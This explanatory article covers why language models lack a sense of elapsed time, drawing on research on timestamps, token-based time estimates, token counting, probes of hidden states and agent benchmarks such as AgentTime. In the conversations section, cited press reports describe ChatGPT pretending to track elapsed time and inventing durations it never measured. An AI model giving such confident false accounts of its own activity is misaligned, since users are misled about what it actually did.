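# Why language models misjudge how much time has passed

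## What a language model is given to know about time

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. They can plan a week, convert time zones and explain how long rice takes to cook, but the model has no clock. Suppose a user tells an assistant at noon that they have just put a stained jumper in a bowl of cold water, and the assistant recommends soaking it for thirty minutes. The user goes out, returns at three o'clock and asks, "Should I take it out now?" The assistant tells them to wait the full half hour, though three hours have passed.

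By then the jumper has soaked for three hours, but in the model's input the question comes right after the advice, just as it would if the user had typed it three seconds later. The model never had two clock readings to subtract, so its mistake was not an error in subtraction.

### One exchange, step by step

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model's context is everything it is given when it writes a reply: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier messages from both sides, the results of any tools, and the newest message. Separate software, called the harness, assembles the context, runs the tools and decides when to call the model. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, works the same way. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) count the harness as part of the agent in *AgentTime*,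 a benchmark of how well agents manage their own running time. They write that the model inside the agent has no internal clock and can only infer the time from its context.

At noon the harness sends the model the instructions and the message about the jumper. The model processes that text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again on the longer text. This process adds one token at a time to the reply and stops when the model produces an end-of-turn marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

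In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) divide the cycle into an active state, which runs from the processing of the input to the last token of the reply, and a standby state, in which the model computes nothing. The user's three hours fall entirely within standby. A person who dozed through them could notice on waking that they were hungry or that it was dark outside, but the model has no process running during standby that the wait could affect.

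At three o'clock the harness sends the whole conversation again, followed by the new question. Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, a documentation page for the programming agent Claude Code, explains that the model retains nothing between requests, so Claude Code re-sends the system prompt, the project's background material, and every earlier message and tool result, with the new message at the end. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also describes requests to its models as independent and stateless, so nothing carries over unless the developer includes it in the new request or has OpenAI store it.

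The messages contain very little information about time. In the examples in Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the guide for developers who call Claude directly, each message has one field for the speaker's role and one for the content. The reply includes an identifier, a reason for stopping and a count of the tokens read and written, but no start time or duration. Developers can even write the assistant's earlier messages themselves, and Claude will continue from those. So when advice from noon is sent back to Claude at three o'clock, nothing in the text shows how long it took to write, or even that Claude wrote it.

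Both companies can also store the transcript of a conversation on their servers, so the developer doesn't have to send it each time. Storing it there changes little for the model. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input to each later request.

The text does record order. As Wang and colleagues point out, earlier tokens precede later ones much as earlier events precede later ones, so a model can tell that the advice came before the question. But the 300th token comes one place after the 299th whether the user typed them in the same second or hours apart.

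Oddly enough, one part of the system does react to the pause. To save work, Anthropic keeps the results of processing a conversation for a while and reuses them when the next request begins with identical text. These stored results expire after five minutes or an hour without use, depending on the setting, and so the first reply after a break can be noticeably slower. A timer on the server has registered the gap, and the user may notice the delay, but the model receives the same words either way. (Claude Code can also replace a long conversation with a summary while the user is idle. In that case the pause does alter the text, though a summary is still no clock reading.)

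A few newer systems don't use turns, so position in the context can indicate how much time has passed. *Interaction Models*, a research preview announcement from the AI company Thinking Machines, presents a model that takes in audio, video and text in 200-millisecond slices and produces output in slices of the same length. Silent slices stay in the context too, so in principle counting the slices since an event gives the time since it happened. *MiniCPM-o 4.5* (2026) describes a similar scheme, in which the model takes in new input and produces its next output within each short time window.

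Thinking Machines claims "a direct sense of elapsed time" for its model. The most direct evidence is the company's internal test of whether the model speaks at the moments a user has asked for, such as every four seconds during a breathing exercise. Keeping track of a whole afternoon would be harder. Three hours would come to 54,000 slices of 200 milliseconds, and the company lists very long sessions among the limitations because continuous audio and video fill the context quickly. Ordinary chat models and agents still take turns instead of processing a continuous stream.

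### How the time can reach a model

A turn-based model has access to the current time only if a person or program writes it into the context. Products do this in different ways.

The simplest information about time that a model can be given is the date, which the harness adds to the instructions in one line. The model can then work out a weekday or a person's age. A line that gives only the day would not have helped with the jumper, since noon and three o'clock fall on the same date.

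Timestamps, which are written dates and times attached to messages, files or log entries, give a model more information. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) put one at the start of every message from user, model and tool, in the form 2025-12-04T10:22:44Z (10:22:44 on 4 December 2025, universal time). They also tried a variant in which the surrounding system calculated the elapsed time and gave it to the model. They were concerned with agents that must decide whether to look something up again. An agent should do so for an hour-old share price but not for the radius of the Earth. If it cannot tell how old its information is, it may rely on outdated information or repeat a look-up unnecessarily. Cheng and colleagues say that an agent has temporal blindness when it acts as though no time had passed between messages.

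A clock tool is a function that returns the current or elapsed time, and it helps only if the model calls it. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated users who return to a conversation weeks after booking something like a medical check-up or a visa interview in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*. Four of the five models called the clock in 157 of 168 replies when the prompt left out the date, and sensibly called it less often, in 30 of 168, when the prompt included it. The fifth model, qwen3-vl-plus, called the clock in only one of 42 replies when the date was missing, even though the tool was available.

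Even a model that does call the tool may get a single reading, which gives only the current time. Someone who wakes up and looks at a watch can work out how long they slept only if they remember when they lay down. Similarly, a model that reads the clock at three o'clock can work out the length of an absence that began at noon only if a reading from noon is still in its context.

Agents pick up further cues about time as they work. A program that an agent runs may print how long it took, and log entries often begin with the time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found such cues in every transcript they examined, and many of the agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings when asked how long a task had taken. An agent in a programming environment therefore often has much more information about time than a chat model, even though nobody set out to provide it. A good estimate from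 an agent in a study may come from a log file, in which case it isn't evidence of an inner sense of time.

The user can also mention the time. "I'm back, that took three hours" would have answered the question about the jumper. Su and colleagues included a condition in which the user states the date that the advice should assume. A remark like "I'll do it tonight" is less useful, because it identifies a time only for a reader who knows what day the user wrote it.

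A language model can get the current time from its system prompt, if it is included there, and typical human task durations from its training text. But it has no information about its own speed or how much time has passed since it began its reply, according to *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026). The same 200 tokens of program code might take 4 seconds on a data-centre processor, 8 seconds through a provider's online service, including network delay, and 20 seconds on a consumer graphics card. Some providers now also sell the same model at several speeds. The prompt contains none of this information, so the model could not convert even an exact token count into seconds without being given its speed.

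The model is given just as little information about how long the user takes. Wang and colleagues contrast a user who thinks for minutes and then types a few words with one who pastes in a long passage in a moment. The model has only the length of each message to go on. An agent's work is also delayed by its tools and by any other agents it hands work to. It may find these delays in a log afterwards, but seldom has them beforehand.

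### Five questions about time

Whether a model "knows the time" is really several questions run together, and they call for different information.

| Question | What an answer requires |
|---|---|
| What is the date, or the hour? | One current clock reading |
| How long was the user away? | The time when the last reply ended and the time when the new message arrived |
| How long did the last reply take? | The times when the model began and finished writing it |
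| How long will the next task take? | The model's speed, the amount of text and number of steps the task will need, and the delays of its tools |
| How long do events in the world usually take? | General knowledge, which text supplies |

Of the information about time that a model can be given, the date is the easiest to use. Su and colleagues gave each of five models 70 questions with the relevant dates written out, such as whether an appointment had already passed or what the date would be 30 days later. Four models got 69 or all 70 right. The fifth got 57, and all its errors were on one type of question, which required recognising that a date was in the past. The materials were synthetic and in Chinese, which limits how far the results generalise, but they give little sign that calendar arithmetic holds current models back, though acting on the result is a separate skill.

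Measuring how long a user was away, or how long a reply took, requires two clock readings, and the result depends on when the harness takes them. Cheng and colleagues timestamp each message when it is completed. The time between a user's message and the reply is then roughly how long the reply took. The time between the reply and the user's next message includes reading, typing and any absence, which is why Cheng and colleagues had to model reading and typing separately when they simulated the earlier, uninterrupted part of a conversation. Reading and typing make little difference to the measurement of a three-hour absence, but they may account for all of a ninety-second gap.

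Predicting how long the next task will take is even harder, because work that has not happened has no timestamps. Records of similar earlier work can help when the context contains them. Otherwise the model has to rely on its own speed, and it does not know how fast it works.

Models probably do best on how long things usually take in the world, because training text is full of cooking times, flight times, recovery times after surgery and accounts of how many weeks a kitchen renovation took. Garikaparthi assumes that models have this knowledge and does not test it, so the claim that they do best here is mostly an inference. His experiments offer some indirect support. When he asked models how long they themselves would need for a task, the leading commercial ones tended to give durations on a human scale, up to minutes, for work that they finished in seconds. This is roughly what one would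 expect if models answered questions about themselves with what they had learned about people. A model's confident answer about how long its last reply took, or how long its next task will take, may therefore be a good estimate of how long a person would need.

A model that gives an earlier year as the current one has a separate problem, which comes from the date its training data ends.

### How people judge durations

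People have biological clocks but still misjudge time, in ways regular enough to have names. Researchers use these human errors as a standard of comparison for language models.

Psychologists distinguish between judging a duration when you know beforehand that you will be asked, which lets you attend to time as it passes, and being asked unexpectedly afterwards, when you have to reconstruct the duration from memory. On the usual account, the first kind of judgement depends mostly on attention, so time drags for someone watching a kettle. The second depends mostly on how much there is to remember, so an eventful day seems long in retrospect. A model asked how long its last reply took is closer to the second situation, because it has only the record to go on. It has no obvious counterpart to attending to time as it passes, unless the growing length of its own text can serve as one.

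Vierordt's law holds that people overestimate short durations and underestimate long ones. The German physiologist Karl von Vierordt described it in 1868. Whether a duration counts as short or long depends on the range being judged. Someone judging a series of intervals between two and twenty seconds will tend to guess too high near two and too low near twenty, so the guesses shift toward the middle of the range. At some duration in between, people's guesses are about right.

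The planning fallacy is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take. The psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross studied it in a 1994 paper. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite that paper, along with Vierordt's law, when they ask whether agents share these human biases.

The comparison is weak because people learn to estimate time, however badly, by acting, waiting and seeing how long things took. Garikaparthi observes that a standard language model accumulates no such memories of its own earlier acts. A model's errors may therefore have different causes from a person's, whether they run in the same direction or the opposite one.

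## Text length as a substitute for a clock

A model's context may contain no clock reading, but it always contains text, and text takes time to write. Wang and colleagues propose in their Token-Time Hypothesis that language models treat tokens as units of time and infer how much real time has passed from the length and order of the text. Token time is the amount of text, as distinct from wall-clock time, which an ordinary clock measures.

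### The formula

Wang and colleagues convert one into the other by multiplication:

wall-clock time = number of tokens × seconds per token

Output and input have separate rates. The output rate is the time the model spent generating a reply, divided by the number of tokens in the reply. A model that writes 80 tokens a second has an output rate of 0.0125 seconds per token, so a 300-token reply takes 3.75 seconds. The input rate is the time the user spent preparing a message, divided by the number of tokens in it.

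A model writes at a fairly stable rate because it does roughly the same work for each token. *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026), a study of how a dialogue system could use the time while the user is typing, reports that generation time grew almost linearly with the number of tokens across several models. For one model on one machine, the length of a reply is therefore a good guide to how long it took to generate.

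For user input, the formula works only when the time taken is already known. Dividing that time by the message's token count gives a rate, but the rate is a poor guide to how long the next message will take. In its simulations, *Don't Wait to Reply* calculates the user's time as a fixed thinking delay plus typing time at 30 to 60 words a minute. This works because the researchers choose the delay and the typing speed, which a model in a real conversation does not know.

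### A twelve-minute conversation and a lunch break

The figures in this example are assumptions chosen to be realistic. A user sends six messages of 40 words each and gets six replies of 300 tokens each. The model writes 80 tokens a second, and a token averages three quarters of a word. The user reads 238 words a minute and types 40.

| Activity | Calculation | Time |
|---|---|---|
| The model generates six replies | 1,800 tokens ÷ 80 a second | 22.5 seconds |
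| The user reads them | 1,350 words ÷ 238 a minute | about 5.7 minutes |
| The user types six messages | 240 words ÷ 40 a minute | 6 minutes |
| Whole conversation | | about 12 minutes |

If the user takes a 50-minute lunch break after the third reply, the conversation lasts 62 minutes, but its text is the same as it would be without the break.

Token time works best for the 22.5 seconds of generation, which are about 3% of the shorter conversation and 0.6% of the longer one. A model could still get close to 12 minutes for the shorter conversation from general knowledge of how fast people read and type, but the same reasoning would also give 12 minutes for the longer one, which is 50 minutes too short. In the formula, the user's messages come to about 320 tokens, so lunch raises the input rate (including reading time) from about 2.2 seconds per token to about 11.6. An agent that works without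 waiting for a person has fewer such gaps, so the length of its transcript may be a better guide to its running time.

### Which reply took longer?

To test the hypothesis, Wang and colleagues took 300 pairs of replies from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The replies in each pair answered the same prompt, came from strong models such as GPT-4 or Claude, and differed substantially in length. The researchers showed each pair to the model under test and asked which reply had taken longer to generate, and why.

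They tested six open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B were small, and Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B were larger. The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. The other two, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and QwQ-32B, were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer.

Each model did six versions of the task. In three, the prompt stated that the same model had written both replies at a constant speed, so the longer reply was always the right answer. One of these three versions added nothing more, one added a hint that generation time is proportional to the number of tokens, and one gave the token counts.

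The other three versions replaced the statement about speed with log entries showing when each reply began and ended. In one version, the times agreed with the text lengths. In another, the researchers altered the times so that the longer reply had taken less time, as might happen if a busy server had produced the shorter one. The right answer was then the shorter reply, because logged times are better evidence of duration than text length. The hardest version combined the altered times with accurate token counts.

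The table gives the percentage of right answers, averaged over five runs. Guessing would score 50.

| Model | No cue | Hint | Token counts | Consistent timestamps | Misleading timestamps | Misleading timestamps plus token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7 | 83.0 | 99.4 | 76.8 | 47.7 | 16.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.8 | 71.2 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 26.8 | 12.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 93.5 | 74.0 | 40.1 |
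| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.8 | 84.5 | 99.9 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9 | 92.3 | 100.0 | 99.2 | 98.0 | 94.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 91.5 | 94.8 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.1 |

A model that always picked the longer reply would score 100% in the first four columns and 0% in the last two. A model that subtracted the start time from the end time would score 100% in all three timestamp columns. In the hardest version, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 12.9%, far below chance, so it was nearly always choosing the longer text, although this contradicted the log. QwQ-32B scored 99.1%, so it was following the log.

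Token counts helped when length was the only evidence, but hurt every model when the timestamps disagreed with length. Qwen-2.5-72B fell from 82.5% to 48.8% when the counts appeared beside the misleading times, while the two reasoning models lost little. Wang and colleagues suggest that reasoning models may reason about time in a more sophisticated way, though they leave the mechanism open. These models may also have lost less simply because subtracting two pairs of times and comparing the results is easier for a model that writes out its working.

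The researchers also had Llama-3.3-70B sort the models' explanations by type. With no cue, between 53% and 74% of each model's explanations cited the length of the text, and nearly all the rest cited its content, such as the difficulty of the topic. Answers that cited length were more accurate for every model except Qwen-2.5-7B.

The hint about proportionality pushed the share citing length to 94% or more for every model. Yet accuracy rose by only 0.7 to 4.4 percentage points, and it took the actual token counts to bring the scores close to 100%. Most of the remaining mistakes therefore look like failures to see which text was longer, by models that already had the rule. (The explanations deserve some caution. In the hardest version Llama-3.3-70B cited the timestamps 93% of the time, but only 43% of those answers agreed with them.)

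### What the comparison measures

Wang and colleagues' results support the claim that models associate longer texts with longer writing times. This is narrower than their conclusion that models "can perceive the passage of time" by connecting the two kinds of time.

Other models had written both replies before the test began, so the model under test was comparing two finished documents. A person could similarly judge which of two typed letters took longer to type without having been in the room. Without the statement about constant speed, text length alone could not settle the question, because a fast model can write a long reply in less time than a slow model needs for a short one.

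The task also didn't require an estimate in seconds. A model that estimated one minute per token would give the same answers as a model that estimated its speed accurately. In the versions with misleading timestamps, a model had to ignore text length and read the log to succeed, so QwQ-32B's 99.1% is evidence that it could use a clock reading when it had one, but doesn't show whether it could judge time from the number of tokens.

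These models did connect length with time, which supports the hypothesis because a model could not otherwise use token counts as a clock. In two further experiments by Wang and colleagues, models under time pressure often wrote less, though the researchers acknowledge that "quick" and "brief" may simply be close in meaning for a language model. More direct evidence comes from asking a model, with no cues, how long its own reply took and checking the answer against a clock. When Garikaparthi did this, GPT-4o's estimate was 42 seconds for work that had taken 8.

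The paper appeared in the findings volume of a computational linguistics conference in November 2025, and the models it tested are now several generations old. None were commercial, and Wang and colleagues warn that stronger commercial models might lead to different conclusions. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with newer models. They would probably score higher, since QwQ-32B already scored above 99% in every version with timestamps, but even a perfect score would only measure how well a model compares finished texts.

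The closest recent work removes text length as a cue. In *The Machine's Internal Clock*, Bao and Srikumar (2026) gave 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, pairs of very short stories that were closely matched in length and described events lasting equally long. In one pair, a character named Emily spends the evening either doing household chores or lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan. The models had to say which evening felt longer to Emily or, in another version, which story felt longer to read.

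Psychologists have found that long empty periods seem longer than busy ones, and most models chose the ceiling fan. Across five such illusions, models leaned the same way as the 60 human participants wherever the humans showed an effect. On average, models chose the answer psychology predicts more often than people did, by 17 percentage points. Bao and Srikumar describe this as predicting what would feel longer to a person, which a model can do without timing anything. The results show a good deal about what models have learned of human boredom, but not whether any model can measure its own time.

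### Counting tokens

To use tokens as a clock, a model has to count them, and models are poor at counting their own text. In *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small open models write 1,000 summaries of government reports, with target lengths between 100 and 400 tokens. They then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked how many tokens it contained. The errors grew with the length of the summary, as they did when the models counted words and sentences.

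When the researchers asked for a summary of a particular number of tokens in the same range, the models also missed badly, by 52 to 109 tokens on average. When software interrupted the model after each sentence to insert the number of tokens so far, Qwen3-8B's average miss fell from 52 tokens to 23, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 109 to 34. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, improved only when its prompt also contained an example. The inserted counts gave the models a measurement of length that they could not make reliably themselves, as timestamps do for time.

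Models often miscount even very short texts when they have to answer at once. *Prompt-Based One-Shot Exact Length-Controlled Generation with LLMs* (2025) tested 11 models on single sentences of one to ten units and asked, "How many tokens are in the sentence above?" The models were nearly always right for one or two units, but at ten their average accuracy was below 20%. The question was a little unfair because the expected answer was the number of English words or Chinese characters, so a model that took "tokens" literally could give a sensible answer and be marked wrong. The paper's remedy for writing to an exact length is a visible countdown that the model writes alongside its words, so that at each step it only has to subtract one from the last number.

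*TASE* (2025), a benchmark that includes token counting, found that accuracy fell sharply with length for nearly every model, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was a clear exception. The paper attributes this to o3's architecture or training. Counting item by item in its reasoning before it answers may also help.

In tests for *Length Value Model* (2026), however, closed commercial models asked for an exact number of tokens, between 32 and 1,024, deviated from the target by 66% to 135%. *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) used reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good outputs, to teach a reasoning model to keep to a token length given in its prompt while still solving the problem. So how well a model controls length depends at least partly on what developers have trained it to do.

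### Signals inside the model

A model that gives a wrong answer about length may still have the information. For every token it processes, a model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states, which it uses to predict the next token. Researchers can record the hidden states and train a small separate program, called a probe, to estimate some quantity from them. If the probe's estimates are accurate on new examples, the hidden states contain information about that quantity, whether or not the model can state it.

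In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used probes to estimate the length of a model's reply from hidden states recorded on the user's prompt alone. For models trained to follow instructions, the estimates correlated strongly with the number of tokens the models went on to write.

The researchers then asked the models to estimate the length of each answer before writing it. The instruction-trained models mostly did far worse than the probes. Models without that training did worse still, and their estimates were almost unrelated to the real lengths even when given examples. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Dong and colleagues checked these estimates against answers from an earlier run, and asking for an estimate may itself change the answer. Still, the gap was large, which suggests that models contain information about their upcoming replies that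 they cannot readily report.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured how precise such information is, using simpler probes on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the probes with a baseline that always guesses the median length for the type of task. Before Llama-3.1-8B began to answer a school mathematics problem, a probe estimated the length of its answer with an average error of 42 tokens, against 59 for the baseline. The wording and length of the prompt explained about half of that advantage. When the prompt fixed the length by telling the model to count down from a given number, the probe's average error was only 5 tokens, against 150 for the baseline.

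The estimate often improves as the model writes. On the same mathematics problems, a probe that read the hidden state at every token misjudged the number of tokens remaining by 37 on average, compared with 44 for counting down from the first estimate. So the model's hidden states contain more than a plan fixed at the start.

A smaller experiment looked at points in reasoning text where a model writes "Wait" and turns back to correct itself. At 55 such points in the answers of another model, Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average, while at comparable points it fell by about one. Merzouk and colleagues caution that the probe may simply be responding to the word "Wait" rather than to a change in the model's own estimate of how much work is left.

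Pushing Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states along the direction the probe had found made its answers to mathematics problems longer, and pushing the other way made the answers shorter. This is stronger evidence than a correlation that the signal affects what the model does, though it comes from one model and one type of task. The signal seems to depend on the kind of text. Probes trained on artificial counting tasks beat the median baseline in only 2 of 28 tests on other material, and never on ordinary language.

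Any such plan could only be approximate, because the software picks each token partly at random. The same prompt can therefore produce answers of different lengths, and a reply has no single length to predict before its first token. When Merzouk and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer each mathematics problem ten times, a typical answer was about 35 tokens away from the median of the other nine. *Robust Length Prediction* (2026) treats the length of a reply as a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few replies run far longer than most.

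Other researchers have tried to detect how far through its reasoning a model is. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, divided the reasoning into ten equal parts and trained probes to identify which part a token came from. The best probe was right 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Its accuracy was 21.2% on reasoning longer than 16,000 tokens. The researchers note that the probe could be using a token's position and the usual length of such texts, rather than detecting how near the model was to a solution.

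*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) gives somewhat better evidence that models track their place in a text. When a model reasoned in numbered steps, probes could distinguish the ends of different steps. For the fifth step, their accuracy passed 90% after the model's first few layers.

Models can also learn to report their progress. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues trained models to insert a completion percentage into their reasoning as they went, and the best version was off by about 16 percentage points on mathematics problems. That was more accurate than estimates based only on position and typical length, but a progress bar based on it would not move smoothly.

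### From tokens to seconds

Even a model that could read these signals perfectly would still need to know its speed to work out how many seconds had passed, because the signals can be identical on fast and slow hardware. New hardware could widen the differences in speed. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a new type of chip, calculates that a single user would wait about 3.8 seconds for 2,000 tokens from a certain model on one current high-end processor, and about 0.10 seconds on the proposed design. The second figure is the designers' own estimate for hardware they hope to build.

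Not knowing the generation speed can therefore cause a larger error than miscounting tokens. At 80 tokens a second, the probe's 42-token error on mathematics problems is about half a second. Using the wrong one of the two *Exstill* speeds would make the time estimate wrong by a factor of 38. A progress percentage is even harder to convert into a duration than a token count, because a half-finished reply could have one second left or ten minutes.

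The software that serves the model is much better placed than the model to convert text length into time, because it can count tokens exactly, time its own hardware and read the hidden states. *LEAP* (2026) describes a scheduler that estimates response length from the hidden states already computed for the prompt, and uses the estimates to decide which requests to work on first. Such a system could show a user roughly how many seconds remain, which the model itself has to guess.

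## Estimating how long a conversation or task has lasted

Suppose a user has been working on a cover letter with an assistant and asks, "How long have we been talking?" If every message has a timestamp, the model can subtract the first from the last. But in most chat products, the context contains few time cues (timestamps, logged running times or anything else that shows how much time has passed). The model could reply that it can't tell, but it often gives a duration anyway, which tends to be how long people would normally take to do the same thing.

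A model's estimate of how long a conversation or task has lasted is retrospective. It should be easier to make than a forecast, because the model has a record to consult. Its accuracy depends mostly on whether that record contains times.

### Conversations

Most current models can work out elapsed time when they have timestamps. *Before You Continue* (2026) is a benchmark of everyday conversations in which safe advice depends on timing, such as how long a patient must fast before sedation. In one part, 13 models each answered 234 direct questions about how much time had passed or remained. Answers counted as correct if they were within two minutes of the truth, or within 5% for durations over 40 minutes. The models got 92.4% right on average, and ten of the 13 scored above 95%. The weakest were Claude Haiku 4.5, with 73.1%, and GPT-4o mini, with 52.1%. On a separate set of longer conversations,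 with a median of 13 messages, the average was 85.0%.

The conversations in this benchmark include times, usually one on every message, but most real chats don't. As far as the researchers know, widely used chat products put at most the current date or time in the system prompt. The researchers also discarded 138 questions about duration because the only clue had been a phrase in the user's last message, which the question replaced. This made sense for testing whether models can use information about time, but the discarded questions were probably the closest in the study to someone asking an ordinary chatbot how long they have been talking.

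There is much less controlled evidence for conversations than for tasks. Nobody seems to have published a test in which models estimate the length of an ordinary conversation without time cues, and most of the known cases come from journalists and users. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year Before ChatGPT Can Start* is mainly about ChatGPT's voice mode, which gave a user a time for a run it had not timed. It also reports that when users ask the text version to keep track of a conversation's length, it "seemingly just makes up a duration". The article gives no figures for the text conversations, so it is hard to tell how wrong the answers were or whether they followed any pattern. In Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, the reporter asked ChatGPT to track elapsed time, and it acted as if it were doing so.

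Models can also misjudge the time of day. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude had been telling users to go to sleep, sometimes several times in one conversation. One user wrote that it often did so around 8:30 in the morning. The cause is uncertain, but a long conversation may resemble the late-night conversations in the training text, leading the model to respond as if it were late at night.

Estimates may also be worse for conversations than for tasks, because the time a user spends reading, typing or away can take up most of a conversation and leave little or no trace in its text, as in the earlier example of a chat with a lunch break.

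### Replies that took seconds

When a model works alone, a researcher can time it exactly. Garikaparthi timed models on 68 tasks in seven categories: writing code, debugging, summarising, reasoning, general writing, creative writing and answering questions. The tasks ranged from a program that prints "hello world", the easiest, to an engine for matching patterns in text, among the hardest. He tested GPT-5 and GPT-4o through OpenAI's service, and two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, on local hardware. Single replies took between 1 and 90 seconds, depending on the model and the task. He measured from the request to the end of the response, so the times for the OpenAI models include network delay.

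After each task, he gave the model the task description and its response and asked how long it had taken to generate that response, in seconds. The prompt contained no timing information. (The template has an ellipsis after the response, so the models may have seen only the beginning of the longer ones. If so, they could not even judge how much they had written.)

| Model | Actual time | Model's estimate |
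|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8 seconds | 42 seconds |
| GPT-5 | 19 seconds | 32 seconds |
| OLMo3-7B | 27 seconds | 30 seconds |

The paper gives no retrospective figure for Qwen3-8B. The other three models had the same tasks, and their estimates are all between 30 and 42 seconds, although their actual times differ by a factor of more than three. The fastest model gave the longest estimate. GPT-5's estimate was closer to its actual time than GPT-4o's was, mainly because GPT-5 took longer and the two models gave similar estimates.

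OLMo3-7B's estimate was only three seconds out, and its median ratio of estimated to actual time was 0.94, where 1 would be exact, but this isn't good evidence that the model can judge how long it took. A program that always prints "30 seconds" would get a median ratio of exactly 1 on three tasks that take 10, 30 and 90 seconds, despite having no information about any of them. Its estimates would be 3 times, 1 times and one third of the actual durations, so the overestimate and the underestimate would cancel out in the median.

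Two other measures, the deviation factor and correlation, reveal the problem. The deviation factor is how many times too high or too low an estimate is, so 1 is exact and 2 means either double or half. The program's deviation factors are 3, 1 and 3, and their geometric mean, the usual average for ratios, is about 2.1. Correlation, written *r*, measures whether higher estimates go with longer durations. It is 1 when the two rise together in a perfect straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. The program always gives the same estimate, so its estimates don't increase with duration.

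Garikaparthi reports a correlation of −0.06 for OLMo3-7B, which is almost zero, and says the near-match is probably a coincidence. But his paper lists the same figure for the model's forecasts, and he may have carried it over from there. A coincidence is still plausible, but the paper's evidence for it is weaker than the text suggests.

A high correlation would not be enough to show that a model can judge durations either. A model that guessed from the length of its reply would tend to give higher estimates for slower replies without timing anything, and a model whose estimates were always five times too high would have a perfect correlation. A convincing test would have to find both a small deviation factor and a strong correlation, and rule out other explanations for them.

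Garikaparthi tested whether models could tell which of two tasks had taken them longer, a judgment that might be easier than estimating a single duration. He chose 26 difficult pairs, some with durations less than 5% apart. Before doing the tasks, the models correctly predicted which would take longer in 46% to 58% of pairs, about the rate expected from guessing. None did meaningfully better when asked after completing both tasks.

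### Six jobs with tools

The same study included six larger jobs, in which GPT-5 and GPT-4o worked as agents with a command line, Python and a text editor. The paper reports each estimate as a multiple of the actual time, and multiplying the two gives the approximate estimates below.

| Job | GPT-5 took | GPT-5's estimate | GPT-4o took | GPT-4o's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a landing page | 53 s | 11 min | 8 s | 10 s |
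| Debug a project with several files | 44 s | 5 min | 12 s | 30 s |
| Run a data analysis | 41 s | 3 min | 616 s | 30 s |
| Build a command-line tool | 75 s | 30 s | 615 s | 30 s |
| Restructure old code | 67 s | 31 min | 609 s | under 10 s |
| Write a set of tests | 57 s | 5 min | 611 s | 12 s |

GPT-5 completed all six jobs in about a minute each, but its estimates ranged from half a minute to half an hour. Restructuring old code took it 67 seconds, but its estimate was 28 times too high. A programmer could easily spend half an hour on a job like that. The command-line tool took GPT-5 the longest but got its lowest estimate, so the estimates didn't put the jobs in the right order either.

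GPT-4o erred in the opposite direction on its four longest jobs, estimating half a minute or less when each took about ten minutes. These seem to be the four it failed, since it succeeded at only two of the six. All four ended between 609 and 616 seconds, which looks like a ten-minute limit. The paper doesn't describe what happened during those runs. If GPT-4o spent most of the time waiting for a stalled command, the transcript would contain very little text, and a short estimate based on it would be reasonable.

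### Removing the time cues

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked newer agents the same sort of question and then took away the evidence one piece at a time. Their benchmark, AgentTime, has 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, including science questions, software engineering, web research, document editing and automated research. The main experiments used three agents, each in the harness its developer provides: Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Every run began in a new, isolated environment, and a timer outside it measured how long the agent worked. The researchers removed the original benchmarks' time limits, so that each agent decided for itself when it had finished. (They also tested forecasts and instructions to work for a set time.)

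The retrospective experiment used each agent's finished runs of 23 tasks, none of which had a requested duration. Ten tasks were from CORE-Bench, where an agent reproduces the results of published research, ten were graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, and three were from TUA-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. The researchers asked each agent how many minutes the task had taken and collected two answers in each of five conditions.

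| Condition | What the model received | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A copy of the finished session | The usual tools, plus one that gives the elapsed time |
| Native | A copy of the finished session | The usual tools |
| Context-only | A copy of the finished session | None |
| Replay | A transcript rebuilt from the session's log, with the model's reasoning | None |
| Scrubbed | A rebuilt transcript without time cues or the model's encrypted reasoning | None |

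With the elapsed-time tool, the estimates were almost exact. They changed little across the next three conditions, so an agent didn't need its tools or its harness to make a good estimate. With the time cues, Sol's typical deviation factor was 1.07, which means an error of about 40 seconds for a ten-minute run. Without them, Sol's factor rose to 5.38, and the factors for Fable and Astra rose to about 2.6.

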